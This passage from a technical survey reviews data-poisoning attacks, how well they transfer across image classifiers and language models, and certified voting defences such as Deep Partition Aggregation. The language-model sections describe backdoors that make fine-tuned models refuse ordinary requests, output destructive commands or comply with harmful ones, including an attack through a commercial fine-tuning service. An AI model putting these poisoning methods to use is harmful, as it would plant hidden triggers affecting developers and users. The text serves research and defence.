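- Instances: which training samples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can modify.

Unlike the rest, leverage limits what the attacker can do even with a perfect substitute model. Suciu and colleagues argue that papers on transfer had mostly varied the algorithm, whereas security companies tend to keep their features secret.

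They tested the framework with StingRay, a targeted clean-label attack that starts from samples of the desired class and gives each a few of the target's features. They attacked an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They also attacked Drebin, a linear Android malware detector with 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. For Drebin, the attacker adds features of a malicious app to harmless apps, so that the detector learns to associate those features with harmless software. The attacker could use at most 64 poisons for images and 425 for malware (0.5% of the malware training set).

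Each pair in the table gives two success rates, both as shares of all attempts. The first is the attacker's success rate on their own substitute model. The second is the success rate on the victim when the attacker launches only the attempts that worked on the substitute.

| What the attacker lacked | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% → 70% | 50% → 50% |
| About 40% of the features | 87% → 63% | 77% → 12% |
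| Most of the features (66% for images, 80% for malware) | 84% → 71% | 79% → 3% |
| The algorithm (one layer fewer; a different linear method) | 83% → 65% | 42% → 33% |
| The settings (narrower layers; different regularisation) | 75% → 67% | 38% → 35% |
| Part of the training set (30% for images, 90% for malware) | 73% → 68% | 69% → 27% |
| Control over part of the features (75% fixed for images, about 60% for malware) | 80% → 70% | 32% → 32% |

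Hiding features from the attacker sharply reduced the success of poisoning against malware detectors. An attacker who saw a fifth of the features expected 79% of the attacks to work, but only 3% did. A substitute model trained on so few features is a poor copy of the victim, and its gradient has no component along the hidden features. Hiding training data from the attacker also reduced success, but by less.

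Not knowing the regularisation hurt the attack less than it appears from the table. If the attacker had launched every attempt, including those that failed on the substitute, 48% would have succeeded, almost as many as with full knowledge. The poisons were nearly as effective, and the attacker did worse mainly because the mismatched substitute was a poor guide to which ones to use.

The image results vary much less between conditions. Suciu and colleagues draw some conclusions from the differences, for example that limited leverage can make an attack more effective, but each condition had only 100 targets, so gaps of eight points could easily be chance. The setting also favoured the attacker. The victim was an already trained network that its owner updated in small batches, and the attacker could fill an eighth, half or all of each poisoned batch, whichever worked best. The malware detector,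 by contrast, was trained from scratch on the poisoned data.

Suciu and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on an evasion attack against a digit classifier. The attack's success rate fell from 80% with full knowledge to 20% or less when the attacker lacked some of the features, the architecture or the training data. In their tests, poisons often transferred better than altered test inputs, although the datasets and networks differed.

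Attacks on two more models show how much leverage can matter when the attacker knows everything else. One model predicted which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit, using tweets and public databases. The attacker could influence only the features drawn from Twitter, and 6% of attacks succeeded. The other model predicted data breaches at companies. Attacks on it succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could alter few of the features and 63% of the time when they could alter more.

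### Where the gradient analysis stops

The formula is a straight-line approximation around the poison's starting position, and it does not account for some of Demontis and colleagues' own results. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, the formula implies that poison made on a substitute should never do more damage than poison made on the victim model itself, yet in some of their poisoning experiments it did. Their explanation is that a white-box search on the victim can get stuck at a poor position on an irregular loss surface, while a smoother substitute leads the poison to a better one. The formula cannot describe this because a straight-line approximation has no poor local optima.

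The evidence also comes from two-class problems and mostly shallow models. The poisoning experiments used neural networks only as victims, because efficient indiscriminate attacks on them were still an open problem. A black-box attacker cannot measure alignment, which requires the victim's gradient, so the analysis is better at explaining transfer after the fact than at predicting it.

The same derivation works for targeted attacks if the loss on the target input replaces the validation loss. But a targeted attack either changes the prediction or fails. At a cosine of 0.6, the poison loses 40% of its effect when transferred. It may still succeed if the white-box attack pushes the target far past the decision boundary, but it fails if that attack barely gets the target across.

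Deep networks violate a more basic assumption of the derivation, that a training set determines the trained parameters and so gives the victim a single gradient to align with. A deep network can end up with many different sets of parameters that fit the same data about equally well, depending on the random initial weights and the order of the samples. Even a substitute with the right architecture, data and settings is therefore a different model from the victim. When Suciu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge, the image attack's success rate still fell from 78% on the attacker's model to 70% on the victim, which they traced to nondeterminism in their training software.

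### Poisoning the worst nearby model

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, start from that uncertainty. Ideally, the attacker would consider every model that fits the poisoned data well and choose poisons that work even on the least favourable one. Nobody can search all those models, so He and colleagues look only near one trained model $\theta^*$. In the notation of the previous section, they solve

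$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;L\big(f_{\theta^*(\delta)+v}(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Sharpness is how steeply a loss rises around a trained model. If the attack loss is sharp, a slightly different training run can undo the attack. To account for this, the inner maximisation shifts the parameters by a small amount $v$ in the direction that most weakens the attack. The attacker estimates this shift from one extra gradient and then computes the poisons against the shifted model, for instance by gradient matching.

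This approximation handles small differences between training runs better than large ones. It assumes that the models a victim might train resemble slightly shifted copies of the attacker's model, and random initial weights can easily break that assumption. A model with another architecture has different parameters altogether, so no shift $v$ of the attacker's parameters can produce it. He et al. acknowledge that their approximation does not explicitly account for architecture, and they offer experiments rather than a proof.

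The poisons were computed on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a budget of 1% of CIFAR-10. When the victim was another ResNet-18, adding the sharpness term to gradient matching raised its success rate from about 73% to 80%. With a tighter limit on pixel changes, the gain was larger, from 35% to 48%. On three other architectures, the term added about 5 to 7 percentage points. However, it did not make the poisons noticeably less dependent on the architecture. On VGG11, an older design, the success rate was 43% without the term and 48% with it, in both cases about 59% of the rate on ResNet-18.

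*Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies a backdoor attacker who chooses which of a language model's training samples to poison. Poison sets were selected using one model, LLaMA-3-8B, and were then used unchanged on nine other models. When the backdoor was meant to make a model refuse or comply with requests, many of these sets beat random ones on average, but results were more mixed for a third goal, which the paper calls "command". *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that works regardless of which model the victim trains. The gradient analysis allows for the attacker's goal to affect transfer, since a different goal means a different loss and therefore different gradients, but it can't be used to predict which goals will transfer.

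## Measured transfer across architectures and training settings

The gradient analysis cannot predict how often a poison will work on an unfamiliar victim, so researchers measure this by training new victims on the poisoned data. Huang and colleagues (MetaPoison) and Geiping and colleagues (gradient matching) count an attempt as a success only if the victim assigns the target the attacker's chosen label. Geiping and colleagues note that the victim usually stops giving the correct label before it adopts the attacker's, so their success rates understate how often poisoning makes the victim misclassify the target.

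### Changing the recipe, the architecture and the data

Huang and colleagues tested changes of training recipe and changes of architecture separately, poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images) in both cases. To test the recipe, they computed poisons on a six-layer convolutional network with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no regularisation or augmentation. The poisons were photographs of dogs, and the targets were ten photographs of birds. They then trained 30 victim models per target with the same architecture but other settings. Augmentation slightly lowered the success rate, as did large changes to the learning rate or batch size.

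Gradient matching lost far more in the earlier augmentation test when the attacker had not allowed for the victim's crops and flips. A likely reason is that MetaPoison's substitute models keep changing during the calculation, while gradient matching uses one fixed network. But the comparison is rough because the gradient-matching victims had a different architecture, ResNet-18.

Huang and colleagues exchanged poisons between the six-layer network, VGG13 and ResNet20. Poisons made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on the other two. Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20 than ResNet20's did on VGG13. Gradient alignment at a single point cannot explain this asymmetry, because the angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the substitute. Huang and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal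 values over each batch of images. Their VGG13 lacked this step, and they think it may keep poisons from fitting the substitute too closely. They advise attackers to use the strongest architecture available.

A harder test of gradient matching used a benchmark from Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. Every attack on it gets the same 100 scenarios, a budget of 1% of CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8 on the change to any pixel value, and the victims train from scratch. Geiping and colleagues ran their own attack on it and copied the figures for the older ones:

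| Attack and substitute | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, ResNet-18 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope, ResNet-18 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Clean-label backdoor, ResNet-18 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor, ResNet-18 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
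| Gradient matching, two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The older attacks almost never worked. Some of their few successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since a CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one test image in twelve without any poisoning.

Gradient matching kept four fifths of its success rate on MobileNet-V2 but less than a fifth on VGG11. Adding VGG11s to the ensemble helped against VGG11, but adding more ResNet-18s didn't. Geiping and colleagues conclude that a mixed ensemble lets the same poisoned dataset generalise across architectures. But the mixed ensemble contained all three victim architectures, so the 35% success rate was against a victim the attacker had prepared for. Showing that mixed ensembles help against unknown architectures would have required testing on an architecture left out of the ensemble.

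He and colleagues measured 43% for the same attack, architectures and budget, so the 8% result doesn't depend on the architectures alone. Details such as the pixel limit can evidently matter as much.

The victim may also train on different data from the attacker's. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who posts 1,000 poisoned images on social media, of which the victim collects only 300. To imitate this on ImageNet, they removed a random part of the training set, clean and poisoned images alike. The attack worked in all five runs when they removed half, and in three of five when they removed 70%. When they also trained the substitute on only a random part of the data, the attack worked in four of five runs with half removed and three of five with 70% removed. Five runs is a small sample, and random removal leaves the poisoned fraction unchanged. Both models drew on the same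 collection of images, which an outside attacker might not have.

Geiping and colleagues found that poisons made on one architecture could also work on others that the attacker had not used when the dataset was ImageNet. They averaged over ten runs for each combination, with a budget of 0.1% of the training images. The attack takes all its poisons from one class, and Huang and colleagues point out that 0.1% is the most an attacker can poison in a single class when a dataset has 1,000 classes of equal size, as ImageNet roughly does. An attacker who wants an otter classified as a Labrador retriever therefore has to control roughly all the Labrador images in the dataset. The 1% budget used on CIFAR-10 is only a tenth of the images in one class.

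### Google Cloud AutoML

Both teams also attacked Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's labelled images without revealing the architecture or training settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with the dog poisons they had made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With a budget of 0.5% (250 images), more than 15% of the attacks succeeded (15% of 20 is three). Poisons made on ResNet20 had succeeded over 70% of the time on known architectures, but with twice the budget.

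Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet with a single target, the otter mentioned above, and trained five models on it. One classified the otter as a Labrador. In all five, "Labrador retriever" was among the five most probable labels, which is a measurable effect but doesn't help an attacker who needs the wrong label to come first. The attack also required larger changes to the images, up to 32 per pixel, where 8 had been enough against a ResNet-18 that the attacker knew about. The budget was again 0.1%.

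Poisons can work on a commercial system that the attacker cannot inspect, but the evidence for a useful success rate is limited. The two studies, both from 2020, covered only 25 models and eleven targets in total, and they used the same AutoML model type.

### The original attacks under common conditions

Before setting up their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the original tests of four attacks and then changed one condition at a time. They averaged results over 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen target, class and pretrained network. Many earlier papers had used one or two class pairs or a single trained network.

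The four attacks are feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoors whose poisons have correct labels. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters the images to make them hard to classify and then adds the trigger, which makes the network more likely to rely on it. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisons don't show the trigger. The attacker makes their features resemble those of images with the trigger, as in feature collision.

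| Attack | Re-created test on CIFAR-10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 poisons; the victim fine-tunes all layers of a small AlexNet-type network | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 poisons; the victim fine-tunes the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 50 images per class | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 poisons made on a ResNet-18; the victim trains a narrow ResNet from scratch | 86% |
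| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 poisons; the victim fine-tunes the last layer of an AlexNet-type network | 69% |

These rates were sensitive to how the victim was trained. The original experiments on feature collision and convex polytope used only victims pretrained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Most people trained image networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and Schwarzschild and colleagues found SGD-trained victims significantly harder to poison. Random crops and flips also greatly weakened all four attacks. In these tests, the success rate fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for convex polytope. With a ResNet-18 as the victim, the hidden-trigger backdoor's rate fell as low as 18%.

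Schwarzschild and colleagues also capped the change to each pixel at 8, which weakened every attack. Without such a limit, feature collision had made an image of a cat unrecognisable, although the original paper calls the attack clean-label. The re-created tests still favoured the attacker in one respect, because for three of the attacks the victim fine-tuned on images from the same dataset used for pretraining. In practice, people fine-tune because they have new data.

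Geiping and colleagues saw a similar dependence on architecture when they replaced the gradient-matching objective in their own procedure with older ones. On a six-layer network, the bullseye objective succeeded 79% of the time and feature collision 53%. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the rates were 4% and 1%. The architecture was not the only difference, since they allowed pixel changes of 32 on the small network and 16 on the ResNet-18. But under the same limits, gradient matching succeeded 86% of the time on the small network and 90% on the ResNet-18.

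MetaPoison also did worse in this comparison than in its original paper. Geiping and colleagues measured 42.5% on ResNet-18, while Huang and colleagues had reported 72% on the smaller ResNet20. Geiping's team suspected that MetaPoison's settings might not suit the new conditions, because Huang's team had tuned them for smaller pixel changes combined with a shift in colour. The caveat is fair, but a real attacker would have the same difficulty, since they cannot tune the settings against a victim they have never seen.

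### Backdoors and perturbations of a whole dataset

Plain backdoors with a fixed trigger avoid most of these problems because they need no substitute model. Clean-label backdoors lose some of this advantage because the attacker uses a model to make the images hard to classify. In the re-created test above, poisons made on a ResNet-18 worked 86% of the time on a narrower ResNet. The same attack had near-zero success on the benchmark even when the victim was a ResNet-18, so poor transfer is unlikely to be the cause. A more likely explanation is that the benchmark's pixel limit also applies to the patch. If each pixel can change by only 8 levels out of 255, the patch is too faint for the network to detect easily.

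Hidden-trigger backdoors depend much more on the substitute model. The original version uses feature collision, so it shares that method's weakness when the victim trains its own feature extractor. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaced the collision with gradient matching so that the attack could work on networks trained from scratch. The attacker also retrains the substitute on the poisoned data at intervals while computing the poisons, which keeps the poisons from fitting a single set of weights.

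*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) studies data owners who add faint noise to every image in a dataset before publishing it. The noise makes each image very easy to fit during training, so the network learns the noise and does badly on clean test images. The noise also works on architectures other than the one used to compute it. Adversarial training, in which the victim trains on images altered to raise the model's loss, restores much of the lost accuracy because it makes faint noise an unreliable guide to the label. The victim can also add clean images from elsewhere, since the protection weakens quickly once part of the training set is clean.

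### Fine-tuned language models

In language models, backdoor poisons are usually pairs of a prompt containing the trigger and the response the attacker wants. An attacker can write these pairs without a substitute model, but a substitute can help to choose which prompts to use. *Pick Your Poison* reports that attack success on LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which prompts carried the trigger, with the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisons all fixed.

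The attacks had three separate goals: to make the model refuse ordinary requests, output a destructive command or comply with harmful requests. The budgets were 4, 5 and 2 poisoned samples, respectively, among 100 to 200 clean ones. The method fine-tunes the model on a limited number of poison sets, tests the result of each, then trains a small language model to predict how well other sets will work. After 1,500 runs of fine-tuning and testing, the selected sets succeeded 72%, 92% and 67% of the time on LLaMA-3-8B, while random sets averaged 4%, 39% and 28%.

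To measure transfer, the researchers fine-tuned nine other models on each of ten selected sets and ten random ones. They report the loss on the attacker's desired response when the trigger is present. A lower loss means a stronger attack, and zero would mean that the model is certain to give that response. Each pair below gives the loss for the best selected set, followed by the loss for the best random set.

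| Victim model | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.260 / 0.422 | 0.593 / 0.611 | 0.375 / 0.403 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2.007 / 1.989 | 1.944 / 1.781 | 1.409 / 1.382 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1.266 / 1.274 | 0.375 / 0.396 | 1.058 / 1.087 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.374 / 1.335 | 2.947 / 2.869 | 0.950 / 1.066 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.659 / 0.689 | 1.427 / 2.188 | 0.789 / 0.627 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.590 / 0.591 | 1.310 / 1.245 | 0.750 / 0.783 |
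| Mistral-7B | 0.220 / 0.252 | 0.438 / 0.006 | 0.508 / 0.703 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.497 / 1.525 | 1.347 / 1.528 | 0.575 / 0.692 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.045 / 1.014 | 1.695 / 1.654 | 0.714 / 0.641 |

The selected sets did better on six of the nine models for refusal, four for command and six for compliance. This is weak evidence for the researchers' view that effective poison sets partly generalise across architectures. If selection made no difference, six or more wins out of nine would happen about a quarter of the time. For refusal, over 90% of the summed improvement comes from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model used for selection. An attacker would also have to test all ten sets on a victim model to find the best one for it.

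The victim model mattered much more than how the poison set was selected. For the command goal, the best random set had a loss of 0.006 on Mistral-7B and 2.869 on LLaMA-3.2-1B. Belonging to the same model family did not reliably help. For the command goal, selected sets kept a small average advantage within the LLaMA family and lost it outside, but for the other two goals the advantage was about the same in both groups. The rankings of ten random sets were more similar between Mistral and Qwen3 than between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3.1.

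The researchers also tried a way to choose poisons that takes less computation. Influence scores use a model's gradients to estimate how much each training sample would contribute to the attack, and the attacker takes the samples with the highest scores. They computed one such score, TRAK, on each of ten models and tested every resulting set on every model. Across the 30 combinations of ten victims and three goals, the victim's own scores never produced the best set. If all ten sources were equally good, the victim's scores would come first about three times by chance. The probability that they never would is about 4%, treating the combinations as independent.

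*Pick Your Poison* concludes from this that influence is specific to each model. That doesn't fit the result well, because scores that captured something specific to a model should work best on that model. The scores seem more likely to be a poor guide on any model. On LLaMA-3-8B, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effect of each sample on its own was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and slightly negative for compliance.

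Selection transferred better between training recipes than between models. The researchers trained their predictor on short fine-tuning runs and used it to choose sets for LLaMA-3-8B runs that were twice as long, with more clean data and more poisons. After testing about ten of the chosen sets at full scale, they reached success rates of 80%, 69% and 58%. A random search that used the same total computation reached 58%, 49% and 48%.

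In another test, the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the poison sets fixed. The attacks failed completely when the victim computed each update from the whole training set, as in their main experiments. With ordinary mini-batch SGD, which uses a small random batch for each update, some runs reached up to 71%. A developer who tested only full-batch training would have wrongly concluded that the extra clean data had stopped the attack.

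An attacker who can fine-tune the victim's base model may not need transfer. Through a commercial fine-tuning service, the researchers attacked Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model whose weights and gradients the service did not expose. With two poisons among 202 samples and 200 trial runs, they raised the success rate for refusal to 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. Such access is realistic because many developers fine-tune one of a few widely available models, although the attacker's data and recipe may still differ from the developer's.

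Draganov and colleagues studied attacks with a different goal, which was to give the fine-tuned model a favourable attitude to a chosen person, country or religion. They measured success by asking each model to name its favourites. Their poisoned datasets worked in nearly all the combinations of model and subject they tried, including models from different companies, but the strength of the effect varied a lot. In a follow-up with three more models, the rates for Ronald Reagan were 6% on Gemma-4-12B, 74% on Llama-3.1-8B and 96% on Qwen3-14B. For Catholicism they were 38%, 40% and 12%, so Qwen3-14B was the most affected in the first case and the least affected in the second. Models trained on clean data scored zero throughout.

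Every sample in these datasets was poisoned, so the results are hard to compare with those for backdoors that used two to five samples. The attack affected every model to some degree, which supports the claim that it works regardless of the model, but an effect of 6% is weak.

### Independent replication

Among the clean-label attacks on image classifiers, gradient matching has the best evidence for transfer between architectures, because He and colleagues also observed that transfer in separate experiments. The other image results come from a small group of researchers. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-authored the papers on feature collision, convex polytope, MetaPoison and gradient matching, as well as the benchmark that compares them. The benchmark is more credible because his co-authors published unflattering results about their own earlier attacks, but it is not an outside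 check.

Most of the cross-architecture figures also come from CIFAR-10. The evidence that MetaPoison withstands changes to the training recipe comes from one pair of classes, although Huang and colleagues found that pair to be typical when they compared success rates across all pairs without changing the architecture. In their tests and those of Geiping and colleagues, all the victim models whose architecture is known were convolutional networks, so the results can't be assumed to hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The transfer results for language models come from two studies published in 2026, each covering a different attack.

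## Certificates from voting over separate parts of the training set

Unlike the transfer experiments, a certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried, but it is hard to prove anything about how a deep network responds to a changed training set. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), avoid most of this difficulty by training many models on separate parts of the training set and letting them vote. Each training sample affects only one model, so a few poisoned samples can change only a few votes. They present DPA as the first certified defence for individual predictions against attackers who can insert, delete or alter training samples however they like.

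### How the vote limits a poison

A hash function turns each training sample into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing by $k$ decides which of $k$ parts the sample goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. They train one base model on each part alone. To classify a new image, all $k$ base models vote and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lowest number.

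The hash must depend only on the sample. Suppose a developer instead assigned samples by their position in a file, the first to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on. Inserting one image at the top would move every later image to a different part and change all the base models. With the hash, the inserted image goes into one part and the other images stay where they are.

Training must also be repeatable, or a base model's vote could change when its data had not. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which usually makes the vote slightly more accurate because the base models make fewer of the same mistakes.

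Inserting or deleting one sample thus changes one part, one base model and at most one vote. Altering a sample may count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new pixel values can have a different sum and send the image to a different part, which changes two base models. A certificate for ten changes therefore covers ten inserted images but only five altered ones. This matters for clean-label attacks, where the attacker may either alter images the victim already has or add altered copies.

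### From votes to a certified radius

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for some rival $c'$. In the worst case, each of $r$ changes takes a vote from $c$ and gives it to $c'$, so the gap shrinks by $2r$. The winner stays the same if

$$n_c-r\;\ge\;n_{c'}+r+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$$

The last term is 1 if the rival has the lower class number, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Solving for $r$ and taking the most dangerous rival gives the certified radius:

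$$r(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Suppose there are 250 parts, and 150 base models vote "dog", 90 vote "parrot" and 10 vote for other classes. The gap is 60, so 30 changes could produce a 120 to 120 tie between "dog" and "parrot". The radius is 30 if "dog" wins ties, and 29 if "parrot" does, because 30 changes would then be enough to change the prediction.

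The derivation already allows every poison to flip a vote and to land in whichever part suits the attacker, so knowing the hash doesn't help an attacker defeat the certificate. The argument also works in reverse, so a developer can use it when the training data may already contain poisons. If the votes of the existing models give a radius of 30, and at most 30 poisons were inserted, training without them would have produced the same prediction.

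Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool a cleanly trained model. However, an image with a trigger is a different input with its own votes, so a large radius for the plain image doesn't certify the prediction for the version with the trigger.

### More parts, weaker base models

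Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part (average) | Accuracy of a base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
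|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

An ordinary network trained on all the data typically exceeds 99% accuracy on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a developer therefore loses about six percentage points of accuracy in exchange for a proof against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, the loss is over 20 points and the proof covers only nine images, or 0.018% of the training set, whereas the clean-label experiments on CIFAR-10 usually let the attacker poison 500.

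Using more parts raises the limit on the certified radius but leaves each base model with less training data. With $k$ base models, the radius cannot exceed $k/2$, because changing half the votes can overturn even a unanimous result. A certificate against 500 insertions therefore needs at least 1,000 parts. On CIFAR-10, each base model would then learn from about five images per class, and the vote would be wrong more often than right even without an attack.

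The best number of parts depends on the size of attack the developer expects. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compared 50 and 250 parts on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 10, certified accuracy was 46% with 50 parts and 44% with 250. At a budget of 20, it was 19% with 50 parts and 34% with 250. An ensemble of 50 can certify a budget of at most 25, so certifying a budget of 20 requires a nearly unanimous vote, and few votes are that close to unanimous.

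Voting recovers much of the accuracy that splitting the data loses. With 3,000 parts on MNIST, a single base model is wrong half the time, but the wrong votes are spread over nine classes, so the correct class can still get the most votes. Voting helps only to the extent that the base models make different mistakes. The gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller, presumably because some photographs are hard for any network trained on so few examples. Wang and Feizi found that even three parts reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 35.9% on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

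### Overlapping parts

DPA's proof assumes that every poison moves a vote from the leading class to the runner-up. A poison has no such effect if it lands in a part whose base model already votes for the runner-up, but the attacker can avoid those parts. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation limits that choice by making each poison affect a mixed group of models.

The developer splits the training set into $kd$ small pieces and copies each piece into $d$ of $kd$ overlapping training sets. A base model still sees $1/k$ of the data on average, and a sample still reaches $1/k$ of the base models. Within the group of $d$ models that a poison reaches, each model that votes for the leader can reduce the gap by two, each that votes for a third class by one, and each that votes for the runner-up by nothing. The most that a poison in piece $j$ can take off the gap between $c$ and $c'$ is therefore

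$$p_j=\sum_{i\in G_j}\big(1+\mathbb{1}[f_i(x)=c]-\mathbb{1}[f_i(x)=c']\big)$$

where $G_j$ is the group of models that use piece $j$. A prediction is safe against $r$ changes if, for every rival, the $r$ largest values of $p_j$ add up to no more than $n_c-n_{c'}-\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$. With $d=1$ this is DPA again.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with six DPA models, of which three vote "cat" and one each votes "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poison can change a "cat" vote to "dog" and produce a tie at two votes each. With $d=2$ there are 12 models, and in the same proportions six vote "cat" and two vote for each of the other classes. If the two models that each piece reaches disagree before poisoning, one poison can take only one vote from "cat" while giving two to "dog", so "cat" still wins by five votes to four.

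The measured gains were modest. With $d=32$, certified accuracy rose by at most 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB, and clean accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10 with $k=50$, which requires training 1,600 networks, the new proof gave 38% of test images a larger radius than DPA's proof would have for the same models, but the average increase among those images was only 1.2 samples.

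### A second round of voting

DPA also ignores how the base models that vote for other classes score the two classes with the most votes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores in a second round of voting. The models first vote as in DPA, and then every model votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher.

Suppose 22 of 50 models vote "dog", 14 vote "cat" and 14 vote for other classes, with ties going to "dog". The gap of 8 between "dog" and "cat" gives DPA a radius of 4. If ten of the 14 models that voted for other classes prefer "dog" to "cat", "dog" wins the run-off 32 to 18. The gap of 14 raises the radius to 7, provided that no other attack needs fewer changes.

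The attacker has other routes, which complicate the proof. They could lift two classes above "dog" in the first round, so that "dog" never reaches the second. They could also help a third class overtake "cat" and then beat "dog" in the run-off, which might mean taking votes from the original runner-up. Rezaei and colleagues compute a lower bound on the number of poisons for each route and certify the smallest.

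The table gives the certified accuracy that Rezaei and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 with $k=50$. An anonymous reviewer of their paper suggested Boosted DPA, which trains 32 networks with different seeds on each part and averages their scores to produce that part's single vote.

| Method | Networks | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
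| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Boosted DPA | 1,600 | 65.8% | 60.9% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The run-off adds two to three points to DPA here, and up to 4.7 on MNIST, without extra training. It can slightly lower accuracy at small budgets because it also uses the class rankings of models that misclassify the image.

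Rezaei and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 27 points over the previous best method, which is the difference between the last row and plain Finite Aggregation at a budget of 20. Nearly all of it comes from the boosting, and the run-off contributed 0.7 points. The boosted figure is also odd, because certified accuracy at that budget was only 26% with 16 networks per part, and doubling the number of networks added 21 points. On GTSRB with 50 parts, the same doubling added less than one point at that budget. Until someone repeats the CIFAR-10 result, a gain of a few points is a safer estimate of what these refinements achieve.

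### Certifying a whole test set

These figures all assume that the attacker can choose a new set of poisons for each test image. That assumption is right for a targeted attack on one image, but too generous for an indiscriminate attack, in which the attacker has to damage many predictions with a single poisoned training set. Wang and colleagues give an example with two test images in which the budget is enough to flip either prediction but not both. Certifying each image separately gives a certified accuracy of 0%, although one of the two predictions must stay correct.

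A collective certificate is a lower bound on accuracy over the whole test set under a single attack. Wang and colleagues reserve the term "certified accuracy" for this number and call the image-by-image figure the "certified fraction". Computing the collective certificate for Finite Aggregation means going through every set of at most $r$ pieces that the attacker could poison, counting the test images that remain provably correct for each set, and taking the lowest count. The number of sets grows very quickly, reaching about 10 billion with 50 pieces and $r = 10$.

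Wang and colleagues report that DPA with 50 parts had a clean accuracy of 70.15% on CIFAR-10. For a budget of one, its certified accuracy was 67.85% image by image and 68.79% collectively, so about two fifths of the predictions that looked vulnerable individually would survive any single poison aimed at all of them. On MNIST the two certified figures were equal. A budget of one is too small to show how much collective certificates help against realistic attacks. A 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues studied the collective robustness of bagging, a related method that trains each model on a random sample of the data. Rezaei and colleagues describe that work as certifying test accuracy without certifying any particular prediction.

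### Shared features and the clean data they need

Base models are weak mainly because each has to learn image features from scratch. Levine and Feizi's second method, SS-DPA, avoids this and defends against attackers who can only change labels. The developer first trains a feature extractor on all the images without their labels, then trains each base model on those features with the labels from its own part.

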